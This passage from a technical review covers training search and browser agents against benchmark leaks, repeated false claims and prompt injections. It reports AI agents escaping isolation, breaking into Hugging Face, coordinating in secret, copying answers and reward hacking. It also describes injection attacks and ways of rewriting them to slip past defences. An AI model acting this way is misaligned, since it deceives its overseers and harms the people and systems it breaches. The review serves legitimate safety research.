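2. The browser runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the software inside it can reach.
3. The agent gets an ordinary request, such as to download a podcast episode from YouTube. It works out the real address and tries to go there.
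4. The sandbox intercepts the connection before it reaches the internet and sends it to a *proxy*, a program that stands in for the website. The proxy returns the synthetic site.
5. Chrome normally blocks impostors by checking each site's certificate, a digital proof of identity. Google controls this copy of Chrome, so it can make the browser accept certificates that the proxy creates for each address.
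6. The next test starts from a clean copy, so nothing the agent changed carries over.

Google found that putting all the synthetic sites under one artificial address, the easier option, made the model suspect a test. Static or half-finished sites often did too. A model that suspects a test may behave differently than it would with a real user. It may also look for the answers, as Opus 4.6 did when it identified BrowseComp and then decrypted its answer key.

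Google built the system to check that agents are safe and reliable, partly by planting prompt injections in the synthetic pages. To teach a model to weigh evidence, trainers would also need sites that disagree about facts and other pages that settle the disagreement. Invented facts would work well for this, although the model might again learn to tell true sites from false ones by their style.

Saved copies of real websites would preserve more of the web's variety, but they could also contain leaks. Trainers could search the saved pages for leaks and delete them before training, which they can't do on the live web.

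### Blocklists, dates, markers and private questions

Trainers who use the live web often rely on blocklists of known leaks. The newly detected BrowseComp cases are evidence that these lists miss some leaks, since Anthropic had to expand its blocklist before rerunning the questions. A broader list would block many harmless pages. On MedXpertQA, suspicious addresses appeared in the search results for 994 questions, but the agent found a leaked answer for only 23. Blocking every suspicious address would also block sites such as GitHub, which an agent may need for legitimate work.

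Date cut-offs are essential in forecasting but offer less protection for other questions. A cut-off just before a question set's release removes copies of the set, but not any older exam or article that its makers took a question from. Using only recent questions doesn't prevent leaks either. Wang and colleagues found leaks for MedXpertQA and Humanity's Last Exam, both fairly new, and attribute them mainly to research papers, data-hosting sites and forums.

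Some publishers put a marker string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find and remove copies. This works only if developers look for the string and every copy keeps it. A student who types an exam question into a flashcard site will leave the marker out.

An agent cannot find a private question set on the public web. Wang and colleagues recommend private sets, or questions generated fresh for each test. Privacy is not enough for training, because the rewards gradually reveal the answers to a model that sees the same questions repeatedly, as Rahman and colleagues' Llama model did with its eight problems. A private set can also leak if someone breaks into the computer that stores it, as happened in July 2026.

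### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where many developers store models and datasets. The agents also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

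In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the attack instead seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding the scorer. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

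The agents had already found a shortcut to the flags. But ExploitGym's published paper led them to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they looked for a way to pass that check. OpenAI's version had no such check and would have accepted the flags they already had, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly looking for information about the scorer, and about 30% for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and the motives overlap: 97 agents showed some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions. OpenAI gives more weight to cheating by looking up solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. Both accounts can be right, since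 the agents looked for solutions first, and many continued after they had the flags because of what they believed about the scorer.

The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared message board. Some were impossible, although ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended this. Isolation can also make a task impossible. OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in May that depended on files stored online, but the agent had no internet access and kept trying to get around the restriction. Only cheating can earn a reward on such a task, so trainers who seal an environment need to check that each task can still be completed inside it.

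The break-in happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't by itself show what models learn in training. But OpenAI also examined a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. During that run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behavior. In another case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a software package. The reference and the comparison with it were both correct, but the agent obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward.

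OpenAI has since strengthened its isolation so that a single security failure should not give agents access to the internet. It also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. In a test after the incident, the standard ChatGPT system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But even a rare behaviour can cause trouble at the scale of the ExploitGym runs, in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.

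OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This gives an agent a reason to stop when its task is impossible. But even ExploitGym's developers could not always tell which tasks were impossible. If trainers also reward stopping on tasks that are hard but possible, they will teach the model to give up on them.

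## Teaching search agents to weigh false and repeated claims

A search agent that can't access the stored answer has to rely on the pages it finds. It learns to weigh them only if trusting the wrong page lowers its reward, as Premise 5 requires. Ordinary question sets rarely include such pages, so researchers have added them, first with useless passages and later with false claims that many pages repeat.

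### Adding noise to the search results, or removing it

The first attempts used supervised fine-tuning. RetRobust (2023) trained models on questions paired with both relevant and irrelevant passages. RAFT (2024) mixed the document containing the answer with distractors, and omitted that document from some examples. RAAT (2024) added passages that state a wrong answer, and trained on whichever kind of noise the model was handling worst. In each case the trainers supplied the passages, so the model learned how to read search results but not when to search again.

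Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSearch*, brought noise into reinforcement learning with a simulated search engine that writes five short documents for each query. To train this simulator, they collected documents from a real search engine and had a language model judge whether each one contained enough information to answer its query. The simulator learned to write both sorts, and a single word in its prompt, "useful" or "noisy", selects between them. The chance of noisy documents at step $i$ of $m$ is

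$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m}-1}{b-1}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the chances at the start and end, and $b$ is normally 4. If the chance rises from 0 to 50%, it is 7% a quarter of the way through training, 17% at the halfway point and 30% at three quarters. The policy can therefore learn the task before the results get bad.

In ZeroSearch, Sun and colleagues report that an agent trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator did better on real Google results than one trained with a real search engine. The simulator's "noisy" documents are simply ones that don't answer the query, so an agent that believes every document that does state an answer may lose little reward. When Yang and colleagues later planted one false page per question in their work on EchoSpec, the released ZeroSearch agent switched to the false answer on 53.0% of the questions it had otherwise answered correctly,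 the highest rate among seven released search agents. The agents differ in too many ways to attribute this to the noisy documents, but nothing in the comparison suggests that those documents helped the agent resist false claims.

*Search-GRT* (Kumar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) instead cleans up the search results during training. An untrained agent writes poor queries, finds nothing useful and earns no reward, so it has little to learn from. For each training question, the method limits the search to the 300 documents most similar to each known piece of supporting evidence, or to the question and answer combined if the dataset doesn't identify the evidence. At test time the agent searches all of Wikipedia. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way got 29.7% of multi-step questions right, averaged over four sets, compared with 20.6% for one trained with Search-R1's unrestricted search.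 It did slightly worse on PopQA, a set of simpler questions.

These two approaches are compatible. An agent may need clean results early in training and noisy ones later, which is the order ZeroSearch uses. Filtering by similarity also doesn't remove false pages. The Orison review, for example, closely resembles the supplier question and could easily pass the filter. Kumar and colleagues didn't test their agent on false passages.

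### How repetition overrides evidence

News sites and aggregators copy one another, so a single claim can fill a page of search results while the source that settles the question appears once. An *echo* is a copy or paraphrase that adds no independent evidence. Yang and colleagues first measured how echoes affect search agents, then trained an agent to resist them.

The researchers used 1,114 questions that take several steps to answer, each with a known Wikipedia passage, called the primary evidence, that states the answer. A language model wrote short passages asserting a plausible wrong answer, and the researchers added one, three or eight of these to a collection of 21 million passages that still included the primary evidence. An agent could make four searches and saw three passages each time. *Deference* is the share of an agent's originally correct answers that it replaced with the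 planted wrong answer.

With eight echoes of a false claim, five untrained models and seven released search agents deferred to it on 58% to 73% of questions. Size did not help, since a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model deferred on 63% of questions and a 7-billion-parameter one on 61%. The agents also followed echoes of the true answer, and eight of them raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. Either kind of echo made Search-R1 stop sooner, after 1.9 searches instead of 2.5.

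For the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, deference depended heavily on whether it had found the primary evidence:

| | One echo | Three echoes | Eight echoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the primary evidence | 52.6% | 26.3% | 20.1% |
| Deference when it did | 39.2% | 31.4% | 30.8% |
| Deference when it didn't | 52.2% | 67.1% | 69.7% |

Failure to find the evidence explains only part of the agents' deference to echoes. Yang and colleagues conclude that this is where the agents fail, because they resist eight echoes as well as one when the evidence is in view. But if the model had still found the evidence 52.6% of the time with eight echoes, and the other rates had stayed the same, its deference would still have been 49%, down from 62%. The agents that found the evidence may also have been working on easier questions. When Yang and colleagues forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches,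 it found the evidence about twice as often, but its deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%. It tended to search for the planted answer by name, and it sometimes gave that answer even after retrieving the evidence against it.

Yang and colleagues also argue that exact-match training makes deference worse, but their mixed results better support the weaker claim that it does not cure the problem. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it raised deference from 58.8% to 67.7% under eight echoes but lowered it from 41.9% to 35.2% under one. In a Llama model, it lowered deference slightly at every number of echoes.

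The effect of exact-match training on abstention is clearer. Yang and colleagues deleted the primary evidence and told the agent that it could abstain. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 47% of questions. After 100 steps of exact-match training, it abstained on only 3% to 14%, depending on the run. Abstaining always scores 0, so a guess that might be right scores better on average. But much of the lost abstention had not depended on whether the evidence was missing. The models they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often without the evidence than with it.

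### Five versions of the same question

EchoSpec trains an agent on altered versions of the collection, each with a known right response. Suppose a single article states that the supplier is Brindle Components. The five alterations would be:

| Alteration | Right response | Habit it penalizes |
|---|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the article | Brindle | Distrusting anything repeated |
| Add echoes that name Orison | Brindle | Following the majority |
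| Add the same echoes, but naming Brindle | Brindle | Rejecting any answer that echoes give |
| Edit the article to name Orison | Orison | Answering from memory |
| Delete the article and related passages that give the answer | Abstain | Always answering |

The true and false echoes have identical wording apart from the name, so the agent can't tell which are true from their style or number. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still separate them slightly better than chance, probably because some wrong names are less plausible than the right ones. In the fourth alteration, the reference changes with the article, so the agent can't earn the reward by recalling a fact from pretraining.

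The agent must sometimes search past the echoes before reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so. Under eight echoes, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model was right only 5.5% of the time. If every rollout had that chance, 71% of groups of six would contain no right answer. Yang and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-start, in which the agent imitates successful searches:

1. A 32-billion-parameter model attempts questions from the altered collections. Its prompt includes a note naming the articles that lead to the answer.
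2. A program keeps an attempt only if it reached the primary evidence and gave the right response, or, where the evidence had been deleted, abstained after at least three searches. The program also rejects attempts that mention the note, or that search for an article from the note before any retrieved passage has mentioned it.
3. The program removes the note, and the agent learns to imitate the 3,582 attempts that remain.

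After the warm-start, the agent was right 13.9% of the time under eight echoes. By the same calculation, only 41% of groups would now lack a right answer.

### Setting the price of a wrong answer

The second stage is reinforcement learning with a reward that discourages guessing. A right answer receives a reward of 1 if the agent retrieved the primary evidence and 0.25 if it didn't. Abstaining receives 1 if the evidence is gone and 0 if the question could have been answered. Anything else receives a penalty of $\lambda$, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.1.

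Suppose the agent has found the primary evidence and its answer has a probability $p$ of being right. The expected reward for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\lambda = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

while abstaining earns 0. The agent should therefore answer only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

For $\lambda = 0.1$ the threshold is about 9%, and for $\lambda = 1$ it is 50%. The expected rewards for answering are:

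| Chance of being right | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.045 | −0.90 |
| 30% | +0.23 | −0.40 |
| 60% | +0.56 | +0.20 |

Exact-match training has a $\lambda$ of 0, so the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making.

The threshold rises above 9% when the agent hasn't found the evidence. A right answer then earns only 0.25, while abstaining earns 1 if the evidence has been deleted, which has some probability $d$. The agent should answer only if $p(0.25+\lambda) - \lambda > d$. About one training episode in eight has deleted evidence, so with $d = 1/8$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent needs to be at least 64% sure. A threshold of 9% seems too low to encourage much abstention, so the deleted cases probably discourage guessing more than the penalty does.

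GRPO would erase the penalty's size in groups with no right answer. Suppose two of eight rollouts abstain on an answerable question and six answer wrongly. The mean reward is $-0.75\lambda$. An abstention is $0.75\lambda$ above the mean and a wrong answer is $0.25\lambda$ below it. The standard deviation is $\lambda\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433\lambda$, so dividing by it cancels $\lambda$:

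| | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention, with division | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer, with division | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Abstention, without division | +0.075 | +0.75 |
| Wrong answer, without division | −0.025 | −0.25 |

With the division, even a tiny penalty pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a large one would. When Yang and colleagues tried this with $\lambda = 0.1$, abstention on answerable questions reached 61% to 79% within 50 steps. EchoSpec subtracts the mean but doesn't divide.

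This cancellation may also explain a failure that *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes as reward hacking. The training reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and a small fixed amount for abstaining. This is equivalent to penalizing wrong answers, because adding $\lambda$ to rewards of 1 (right), $-\lambda$ (wrong) and 0 (abstain), then dividing by $1+\lambda$, gives 1, 0 and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. An abstention reward of 0.05 should therefore make a model abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Instead, a model trained from scratch with this reward abstained on 99.9% of questions. Under GRPO, if one rollout in a group of eight abstains and the other seven are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right answer would get in its place.

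Their alternative, AWA-RL, sets the abstention reward separately for each question. They first measure how often a model trained without abstention answers the question correctly, then set the reward to

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $p$ is that success rate, or 0.05 if it is lower, and $\gamma$ is what they call a courage factor. With $\gamma = 0.2$, abstaining earns 0.21 on a question the earlier model got right 30% of the time, and 0.04 on one it got right 80% of the time. The reward drops if the current batch contains more abstentions than expected and rises if it contains fewer. For a model that had first learned to imitate 5,000 searches by a stronger one, the results were:

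| Reward for abstaining | Right answers | Abstentions | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

AWA-RL lowered accuracy by about 2 points and raised reliability by 10. Zhang and colleagues also tried adding unanswerable questions without rewarding abstention. When these made up 30% of the questions, abstention reached 52.2% in a model trained from scratch, but only 1.8% in the one that had first learned from demonstrations.

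An abstention reward cannot help an agent that is confident for a bad reason. If the Orison review makes the agent 95% confident in its answer, the agent will answer at either of the thresholds above. AWA-RL was tested on ordinary Wikipedia pages, where this rarely happens. When Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL agent, it deferred to eight echoes on 58.6% of questions and never abstained when the evidence was missing. In one test set, it used up its four searches and asked for a fifth in more than half of the missing-evidence cases. Allowing eight searches raised its abstention rate from zero to less than 1%.

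### What EchoSpec improved

The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B. TrustRAG is a filter that groups similar passages and removes suspicious clusters before the model reads them.

| Version | Deference, one echo | Deference, eight echoes | Found evidence, eight echoes | Right, eight echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| Exact-match training | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% |
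| Penalty for wrong answers, no warm-start | 45.4% | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% |
| Warm-start only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% |
| Untrained, with TrustRAG | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| EchoSpec, with TrustRAG | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% |

EchoSpec cut deference by about two thirds with one echo and by half with eight. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed similar deference, and the 7-billion-parameter agent kept its gains with two search engines it had not trained with. But the agent answered only 16.7% of questions correctly with eight echoes, compared with 27.3% on the unaltered collection, and it still failed to find the primary evidence about three quarters of the time. Two released agents trained only on accuracy were right 12.5% of the time with eight echoes, so EchoSpec's advantage over them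 is much smaller in accuracy than in deference.

The filter did better than training when there were eight echoes and worse when there was only one, as expected, since it looks for clusters. It also removes copies made in good faith. Combining the filter with training worked best, though training a model to resist echoes that a program can remove would make little sense.

The warm-start and the reinforcement learning were both necessary. When the 7-billion-parameter model learned from its own demonstrations instead of the 32-billion-parameter model's, deference under eight echoes was 51.5%. With the larger model's demonstrations, details of the reward mattered less. Giving full reward for right answers without evidence, or removing a bonus for finding the relevant articles, changed deference by no more than the ordinary variation between runs. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 also barely changed deference,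 but it cut abstention on deleted evidence from 37.6% to 20.6%. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run each.

The Qwen version was still poor at judging when to abstain. It abstained on 37.6% of questions with deleted evidence and 27.8% with intact evidence, a 10-point difference no larger than in the untrained models. The Llama version did much better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively. On seven ordinary question sets, the Qwen agent answered fewer questions correctly than Search-R1 (34.9% compared with 38.4%), but was right more often when it answered (47.1% compared with 38.4%).

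### SelectBench's smaller gains

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, removed search strategy from the problem. In their dataset, SelectBench, the search tool returns the same text whatever the agent asks. Each text mixes the evidence for the right answer with planted material, such as a wrong summary, an outdated fact or bad advice about which evidence to use. The reward has three levels:

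- −1 if the agent adopts planted material or never calls the tool.
- +1 if it calls the tool, gives a right and complete answer, and adopts nothing planted.
- 0 for other failures, including an ordinary wrong answer or an unnecessary refusal.

A further penalty discourages very long outputs. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with two versions of this reward, one issued by a phrase-matching program and one by a judge. On 325 test questions, the share that met all the conditions for +1 rose from 22.5% to 25.5% with the program and 26.5% with the judge. The judge-trained model did better than the original on 21 questions and worse on 8. That difference would be significant on its own ($p = 0.024$), but not after correcting for the nine comparisons they had planned ($p = 0.217$). The trained models followed planted instructions about as often as the original.

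The original model already answered 84.9% of questions correctly. Most of its failures were right answers accompanied by a forbidden phrase. The scoring program searches the model's reasoning as well as its answer, and it counts a phrase as rejected only if certain words, such as "false", appear nearby. A model that quotes a false claim to examine it can therefore fail. The success rates probably understate how well the models weighed evidence, and training with the phrase-matching reward may partly teach a model not to repeat certain phrases.

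After training, Chen and colleagues found that the program that built the test set had sometimes replaced the trusted evidence with a sentence that didn't support the answer. They corrected the evidence in 233 of the 325 questions and reran all the tests, and the results above come from that rerun. The stored answers were correct, so checking them alone would not have revealed the fault. In training, such a fault would reward the model for remembering or guessing an answer that its pages don't support.

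SelectBench's small gains suggest that a sensible reward and a set of planted falsehoods may not be enough. They don't show that this kind of training is ineffective, because each version had one run of 130 updates with no warm-start, and the base model differs from EchoSpec's.

### True statements about a different question

A page can also mislead without containing anything false. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture. The agent finds a page that correctly names the film first announced as the winner, and answers with that film. In the supplier case, the page might truthfully say that Orison Fabrication meets two conditions, one of which differs slightly from those in the question.

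The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. For each one, they wrote a closely related question, checked that it had a different answer, and added documents that correctly answered the related question. Accuracy on the original questions fell by an average of 5.9 points across three models and the four benchmarks. Tongyi DeepResearch had the largest drop, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the xbench benchmark, where Gemini 3 Flash lost only 3.3 points. In one set of runs on the xbench questions, Tongyi opened an added document in 74 of 100 cases and Gemini in 2. On another benchmark, Gemini improved from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it used the related question's answer as a clue.

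A filter for false claims can't catch these pages, and removing them would discard useful information. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's conditions fixed and to say exactly what each piece of evidence supports. It then gave the related question's answer in 14.3% of cases, down from 20.7%. However, the added pages still lowered its accuracy by 10.7 points, almost as much as the 12.0 points without these instructions.

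A trusted reference should work here unchanged, since an agent that answers the wrong question loses the reward whether or not the page was true. The trainers only need to include pages that answer a different question. Zhang and colleagues tested prompts rather than training, so we don't yet know how well a model would learn from such pages. EchoSpec's false echoes make a wrong claim about the question being asked, so they give an agent little practice in noticing that a page answers a different one.

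### Attackers who change their methods

A fixed set of planted falsehoods also can't represent an attacker who sees what fails and tries something else. *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates such an attacker with a language model that keeps a pool of up to ten deception strategies and revises it after comparing its successes with its failures. The defending agent's prompt describes the current strategies. The researchers tested five models on three question sets in a closed environment, and counted an attack as successful if the agent used the forged page as evidence or refused to answer because of it.

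| Attack, after the defence was updated | Used the forged page | Refused to answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names swapped by a fixed rule | 8.3% | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| Page optimized for the question | 23.9% | 13.6% | 37.5% |
| Adaptive attack, third round | 17.3% | 47.7% | 64.9% |

The first two columns are averages over the 15 combinations of model and question set. In these averages, the adaptive attack succeeded mainly by making agents give up, and it deceived them less often than the optimized page did. An agent that has learned to abstain when sources conflict may be especially vulnerable, because an attacker can stop it from answering without convincing it of anything. Training cases where the evidence conflicts but can still settle the question would penalize such refusals, as EchoSpec's false echoes do.

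Wang and colleagues changed only the defender's prompt. Trainers could instead let an attacker adapt throughout reinforcement learning. They would want it to fool the agent about half the time, rather than as often as possible, because updates are largest when a group of attempts is evenly split between successes and failures.

### Judging evidence or recognizing a style

A model can resist planted falsehoods because it has learned to check them or because it has learned how they sound. One way to tell is to change who writes them. The echoes in EchoSpec's training data came from Qwen3-32B. Some of the test echoes came from the same model and some from Phi-4, a model from a different developer. With eight echoes, the results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

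| | Echoes by Qwen3-32B | Echoes by Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, deference | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| EchoSpec, deference | 19.0% | 38.8% |
| EchoSpec, found the primary evidence | 27.7% | 24.0% |
| EchoSpec, deference after finding it | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| EchoSpec, deference without finding it | 31.9% | 57.0% |

The two test sets use different questions, but the untrained model deferred about equally on both, so the questions probably don't explain the gap. The agent found the evidence almost as often when the writer was new, and usually believed it. But when it found nothing better than the echoes, it was less likely to doubt them if the writer was new, abstaining 15.2% of the time compared with 30.6% for the familiar writer. This suggests that some of its caution depended on recognizing the familiar writer's style.

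Because true and false echoes are worded identically, an agent can't tell from the wording which echoes are true, but it can still tell which passages are echoes. It can therefore learn to distrust short, unsupported claims and to trust anything that reads like a Wikipedia article. The cases with an edited article reinforce that trust, because the right response matches the edited article. EchoSpec has no cases where the agent should reject a false page that looks like a primary source.

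Agents are therefore most likely to learn discernment from matched cases, in which the same kind of page is right in one version and wrong in another, and only further evidence tells them apart. Irrelevant passages don't provide this, nor do false pages that always share a style or are always in the minority. False pages about familiar facts can teach the wrong lesson, as when Huang and colleagues' search agents learned to rely on memory instead of retrieved text. To extend EchoSpec's approach, trainers could add forged articles that other records contradict, and true articles about slightly different questions. They would also need several writers for the false pages, and would need to reserve at least one for testing. A test with writers familiar from training would have made EchoSpec's agent look about twice as resistant as it was.

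## Training against instructions hidden in the inputs

EchoSpec's agent became somewhat less cautious when a new model wrote the false pages, a kind of failure that Premise 6 rules out. The most thorough tests of this premise use prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers plant in what a model reads. Learning to weigh claims doesn't by itself teach a model to ignore these instructions, since SelectBench's trained models followed them about as often as before training.

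### Two checks on each attempt

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the supplier and email its name to a colleague. One of the pages contains an instruction to forward the user's contracts to an outside address. The trusted reference is the user's request, along with the trainers' record of what they planted. A program can check whether the colleague received "Brindle Components" and whether the contracts went out. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, combine the two checks into one reward:

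$$r = T\,(1-H)$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the agent completed the user's task, and $H$ is 1 if it carried out the planted instruction. An agent that emails the right name but also sends the contracts scores 0. Because the program inspects the agent's actions, text on a page can't influence the grade directly, as it might if a judge assigned it.

Prompt injection differs from a *jailbreak*, in which the user is the attacker and the model only has to refuse. An agent that stops working when it encounters an injection protects the contracts but fails to send the colleague the email.

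### Training for the worst case

*Adversarial training* means training a model on attacks against it. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{d \in D} L(\theta; x, d)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ is a task, $d$ is the planted text and $D$ is the set of texts an attacker could write. The loss $L$ could be $1-r$. The inner part finds the text that does the most damage to the current model, and the outer part adjusts the model to reduce that damage, averaged over tasks.

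Nobody can solve the inner part exactly, because $D$ contains every text that would fit on the page. Trainers instead collect attacks that work and minimize the average loss on those, which can favour the wrong model. Suppose attackers have two techniques, A and B. One model follows 5% of injections that use A and 60% of those that use B, while another follows 20% of each. If 95% of the collected attacks use A, the first model's average is $0.95 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 60 = 7.75\%$, compared with 20% for the second, even though an attacker who tries both techniques will soon find that B works on the first model 60% of the time.

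### Separate fields for instructions and data

The easiest attacks to train on are ones people have already written. StruQ, an early method that trains on such attacks, gives the model one field for instructions and another for data. Trainers plant instructions in the data field, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to respond as if the planted instructions weren't there. If $x$ is the contaminated input and $y^+$ is a response that serves the user, the loss is $-\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)$.

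SecAlign adds an example of what not to do, a response $y^-$ that obeys the planted instruction, and trains the model to prefer $y^+$. The standard loss for such pairs is that of direct preference optimization:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\beta$ is a scale factor, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the good response's probability and cuts the bad one's to a tenth of its starting value, the loss falls to 0.55. It falls by the same amount if the good response's probability stays the same and the bad one's drops to a twentieth. The loss therefore measures how well the model separates the two responses, and it can fall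 without the model getting better at the user's task.

He and colleagues tested Meta-SecAlign, a later version, on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Across five kinds of prewritten attack, the agent carried out the planted instruction in 0.8% of attempts, down from 13.5%. They then used a search program that rewrote each injection up to 248 times, on 40 tasks chosen for being vulnerable. It hijacked the original model on 7 tasks and the trained model on 5.

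Changing how an attack is delivered can be enough to get it past such defences. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 prewritten attacks so that the harmful action looked like part of the normal work and came several steps later. They kept the attacker's goal, the targeted tool and the position of the planted text the same. Successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard, a trained detector that checks the agent's steps. Both defences had apparently learned, in part, what the original attacks looked like.

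### Ranking instructions by source

An *instruction hierarchy* ranks everyone who can put text in front of the model. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) traces it to a 2024 proposal that put system messages first, the user's messages second and tool outputs last. OpenAI has since added a level for application developers, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of sets. Let $B_0$ contain every possible response, and let $C_i$ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions from level $i$. Working down from the top,

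$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if any response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the system message forbids sending contracts outside the company, no response can satisfy both the system message and the page, so the model ignores the page. But if nobody has mentioned contracts, a response could email the supplier's name and also send the contracts. Read literally, the rule would then require the model to obey the page. Protecting against injections requires a stricter principle, which He and colleagues use in their training: tool outputs can supply information for the user's goal but can't authorize a new goal.

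Guo and colleagues built a training set of tasks graded by code. Each task has a high-priority instruction (such as to reply only in a certain format), an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that checks the response. During training, a second language model writes messages meant to make the first one break its instruction. It gets several attempts against the current version of the first model and receives the program's result for each. The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure usually means that the first model handled the conflict between instructions badly.

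A model could pass many such tests by refusing whenever it sees a password. The set therefore includes harmless requests that only look forbidden, and refusing those counts as failure. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Harmless requests handled, same kind of task | 79% | 100% |
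| Harmless requests handled, from another dataset | 91% | 90% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The model also reached the top score on an internal test of prewritten injections against agents, so some of what it learned carried over to a new setting. Human attackers who kept adapting their attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time. The training against needless refusals worked on the kind of task it used, but did not improve results on the other dataset.

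An instruction hierarchy learned in training can still be weak against a persistent attacker. OpenAI trained one into its open model GPT-OSS-20B. He et al. found that prewritten attacks hijacked the model in 47.3% of attempts, and that their search program succeeded on 37 of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

### Attack models that learn

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and others, reported that attackers who adapt can bypass recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Models trained on a limited set of attacks tend to overfit to it. One remedy is to also train an attack model that can keep producing new attacks. As an example, He and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 post on hardening ChatGPT Atlas, its browser agent.

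OpenAI describes a much larger version in a later paper. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attack model together with a varied group of defending models, using about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for one of its recent GPT-5 models. Each round works like this:

1. The program picks an ordinary task, a defending model and a harmful goal, such as leaking private data. It also picks one place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email.
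2. The attack model tests drafts on the defending model, sees what happens, and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real outsider couldn't reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defending model continues the task with the attack in place. It earns reward for resisting and finishing its work, while the attack model earns reward for a valid attack that succeeds.
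5. Both models learn from the result.

When the attack model trained against only one defending model, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several defending models with different strengths led it to look for the particular weakness of each. In a smaller experiment, defending models became more robust when the attack model learned alongside them than when it stayed fixed.

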